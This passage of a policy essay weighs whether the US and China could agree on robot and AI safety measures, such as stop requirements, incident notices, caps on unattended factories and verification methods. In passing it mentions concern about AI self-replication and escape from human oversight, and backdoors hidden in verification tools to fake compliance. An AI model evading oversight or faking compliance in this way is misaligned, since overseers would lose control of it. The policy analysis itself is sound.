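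For robots, this suggests starting with stop requirements, since a robot that doesn't stop on command is an unreliable product. The result is less encouraging for incident notices, which require disclosure, and for caps on factories, which resemble restrictions on inputs. The study had no category for robots, so these conclusions go beyond what Siddiqui and colleagues tested.

They found some concern about self-replication and escape from human oversight in Chinese documents, but much more in American ones. The gap has probably narrowed, because TC260 published its first warning about self-replication five months after they collected their documents. The American sample is also out of date. Executive agencies supplied 161 of its 189 passages, and many of those came from an order by President Biden that Trump later rescinded.

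Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss national security while standards bodies work on the safety of commercial products. Robots fall into both categories, since the same humanoid could work in a warehouse or carry a rifle for the military. Requirements for stopping such robots would be easier to negotiate if they covered commercial uses first.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of cooperation in four areas: verification research, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and AI evaluation methods. For each area, it considers whether cooperation would speed up AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds verification research and protocols the least risky. The protocols include a common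 definition of an AI incident, with rules on which incidents to report, what to say about them and whom to tell.

These are reasoned judgements, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues also did not compare the benefits of cooperating in the four areas, and an area could be safe for cooperation because it is unimportant.

Their question about opportunities for harm is particularly useful for robots. If every robot obeyed the same remote stop command, an enemy who learned it could shut down a country's factories and hospitals at once. A common requirement should therefore specify how quickly and safely a robot stops, but let each operator control its own commands. Bucknall and colleagues similarly worry that a rival could hide a backdoor in verification tools and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing these tools openly and rewarding people who find flaws.

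Later research is mostly about computing power and covers the conditions for an agreement more than robots. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats verification as important to whether agreements are viable, but warns that evaders could use the research as a guide. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the START treaty of 1991, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arms, perhaps the closest comparison. START had detailed technical rules and sophisticated checks. Good verification can reveal cheating, but it can't keep a government in a treaty it wants to leave. Russia, for example, suspended its part in a successor treaty, accusing the United States of breaking it.

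### Why an agreement may be out of reach

The first argument against an agreement is the state of US-China relations. Chris McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the limit. He argues that neither country is ready to stop because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Top American officials also doubt that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times.

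These objections are strong against a treaty with caps and inspections but weaker against a modest agreement on incident notices, and McGuire himself thinks dialogue could build confidence. But even modest agreements depend on the wider US-China relationship. China's account of the Shenzhen summit promised more cooperation on AI, days after its Commerce Ministry had threatened to retaliate against new American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

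Robots are also a growing business that China leads. The larger Chinese robotics companies had revenue of more than 300 billion yuan (about $45 billion) in 2025. Their revenue in the first half of 2026 was 24.5% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). A government would need a strong reason to restrict such an industry. But as the leading exporter, China has the most to lose if a robot disaster frightens foreign buyers, and a rule against unattended robot factories would affect few sales today.

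China also counts on robots to replace the workers it loses as its population ages. This weighs heavily against a national cap but only slightly against keeping people in a few critical plants. Requiring 50 workers in each of 1,000 such plants would take 50,000 people, fewer than one in 10,000 of China's workers.

The military objection is harder to answer. Chinese military institutions are testing humanoids for the battlefield, according to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026). A country that could replace lost drones and robots without workers could fight for longer, so its generals would want the factories that a ban on hardware replication would forbid. An exemption for military plants would make the ban easier to sign but remove much of its value.

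### Why a modest agreement may be possible

The Communist Party seems to value control above almost everything else, and it would probably not tolerate a private company whose AI system ran a supply chain that officials could not shut down. This is a reason for optimism about limits, but officials may also expect robots to increase the Party's control, because robots cannot strike or protest as workers can. A Party that fears its own population might prefer to depend on machines, as long as it believed that it commanded them.

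There are also precedents for cooperating on safety and inspection without revealing secrets. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the devices were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors of a robot factory might similarly use cameras with enough resolution to count people but not to read a screen.

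Permissive action links and the understanding that people decide on the use of nuclear weapons both prevent outcomes that neither government wants, whereas many people want unmanned factories. These precedents therefore support sharing stop mechanisms and perhaps inspection methods, but they give little reason to expect a cap on autonomous physical capability.

The best argument for optimism is that starting with standards would cost little. The industry ministry wants more than 200 companies to apply its humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Companies already expect to pay for testing, so a better test of a robot's stop function would add little to their costs. But standards also help companies sell robots, so they could greatly increase the number of robots while making each one safer.

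Another danger, Bucknall and colleagues warn, is that governments and companies use international standards to favour their own products. China could avoid some of these disputes by acting alone at first. Its proposed mandatory standard on the mechanical safety of humanoids could include a test of whether a robot still stops after it has learned new behaviour. The test would bind the makers of most of the world's humanoids without a treaty, and American regulators could copy it.
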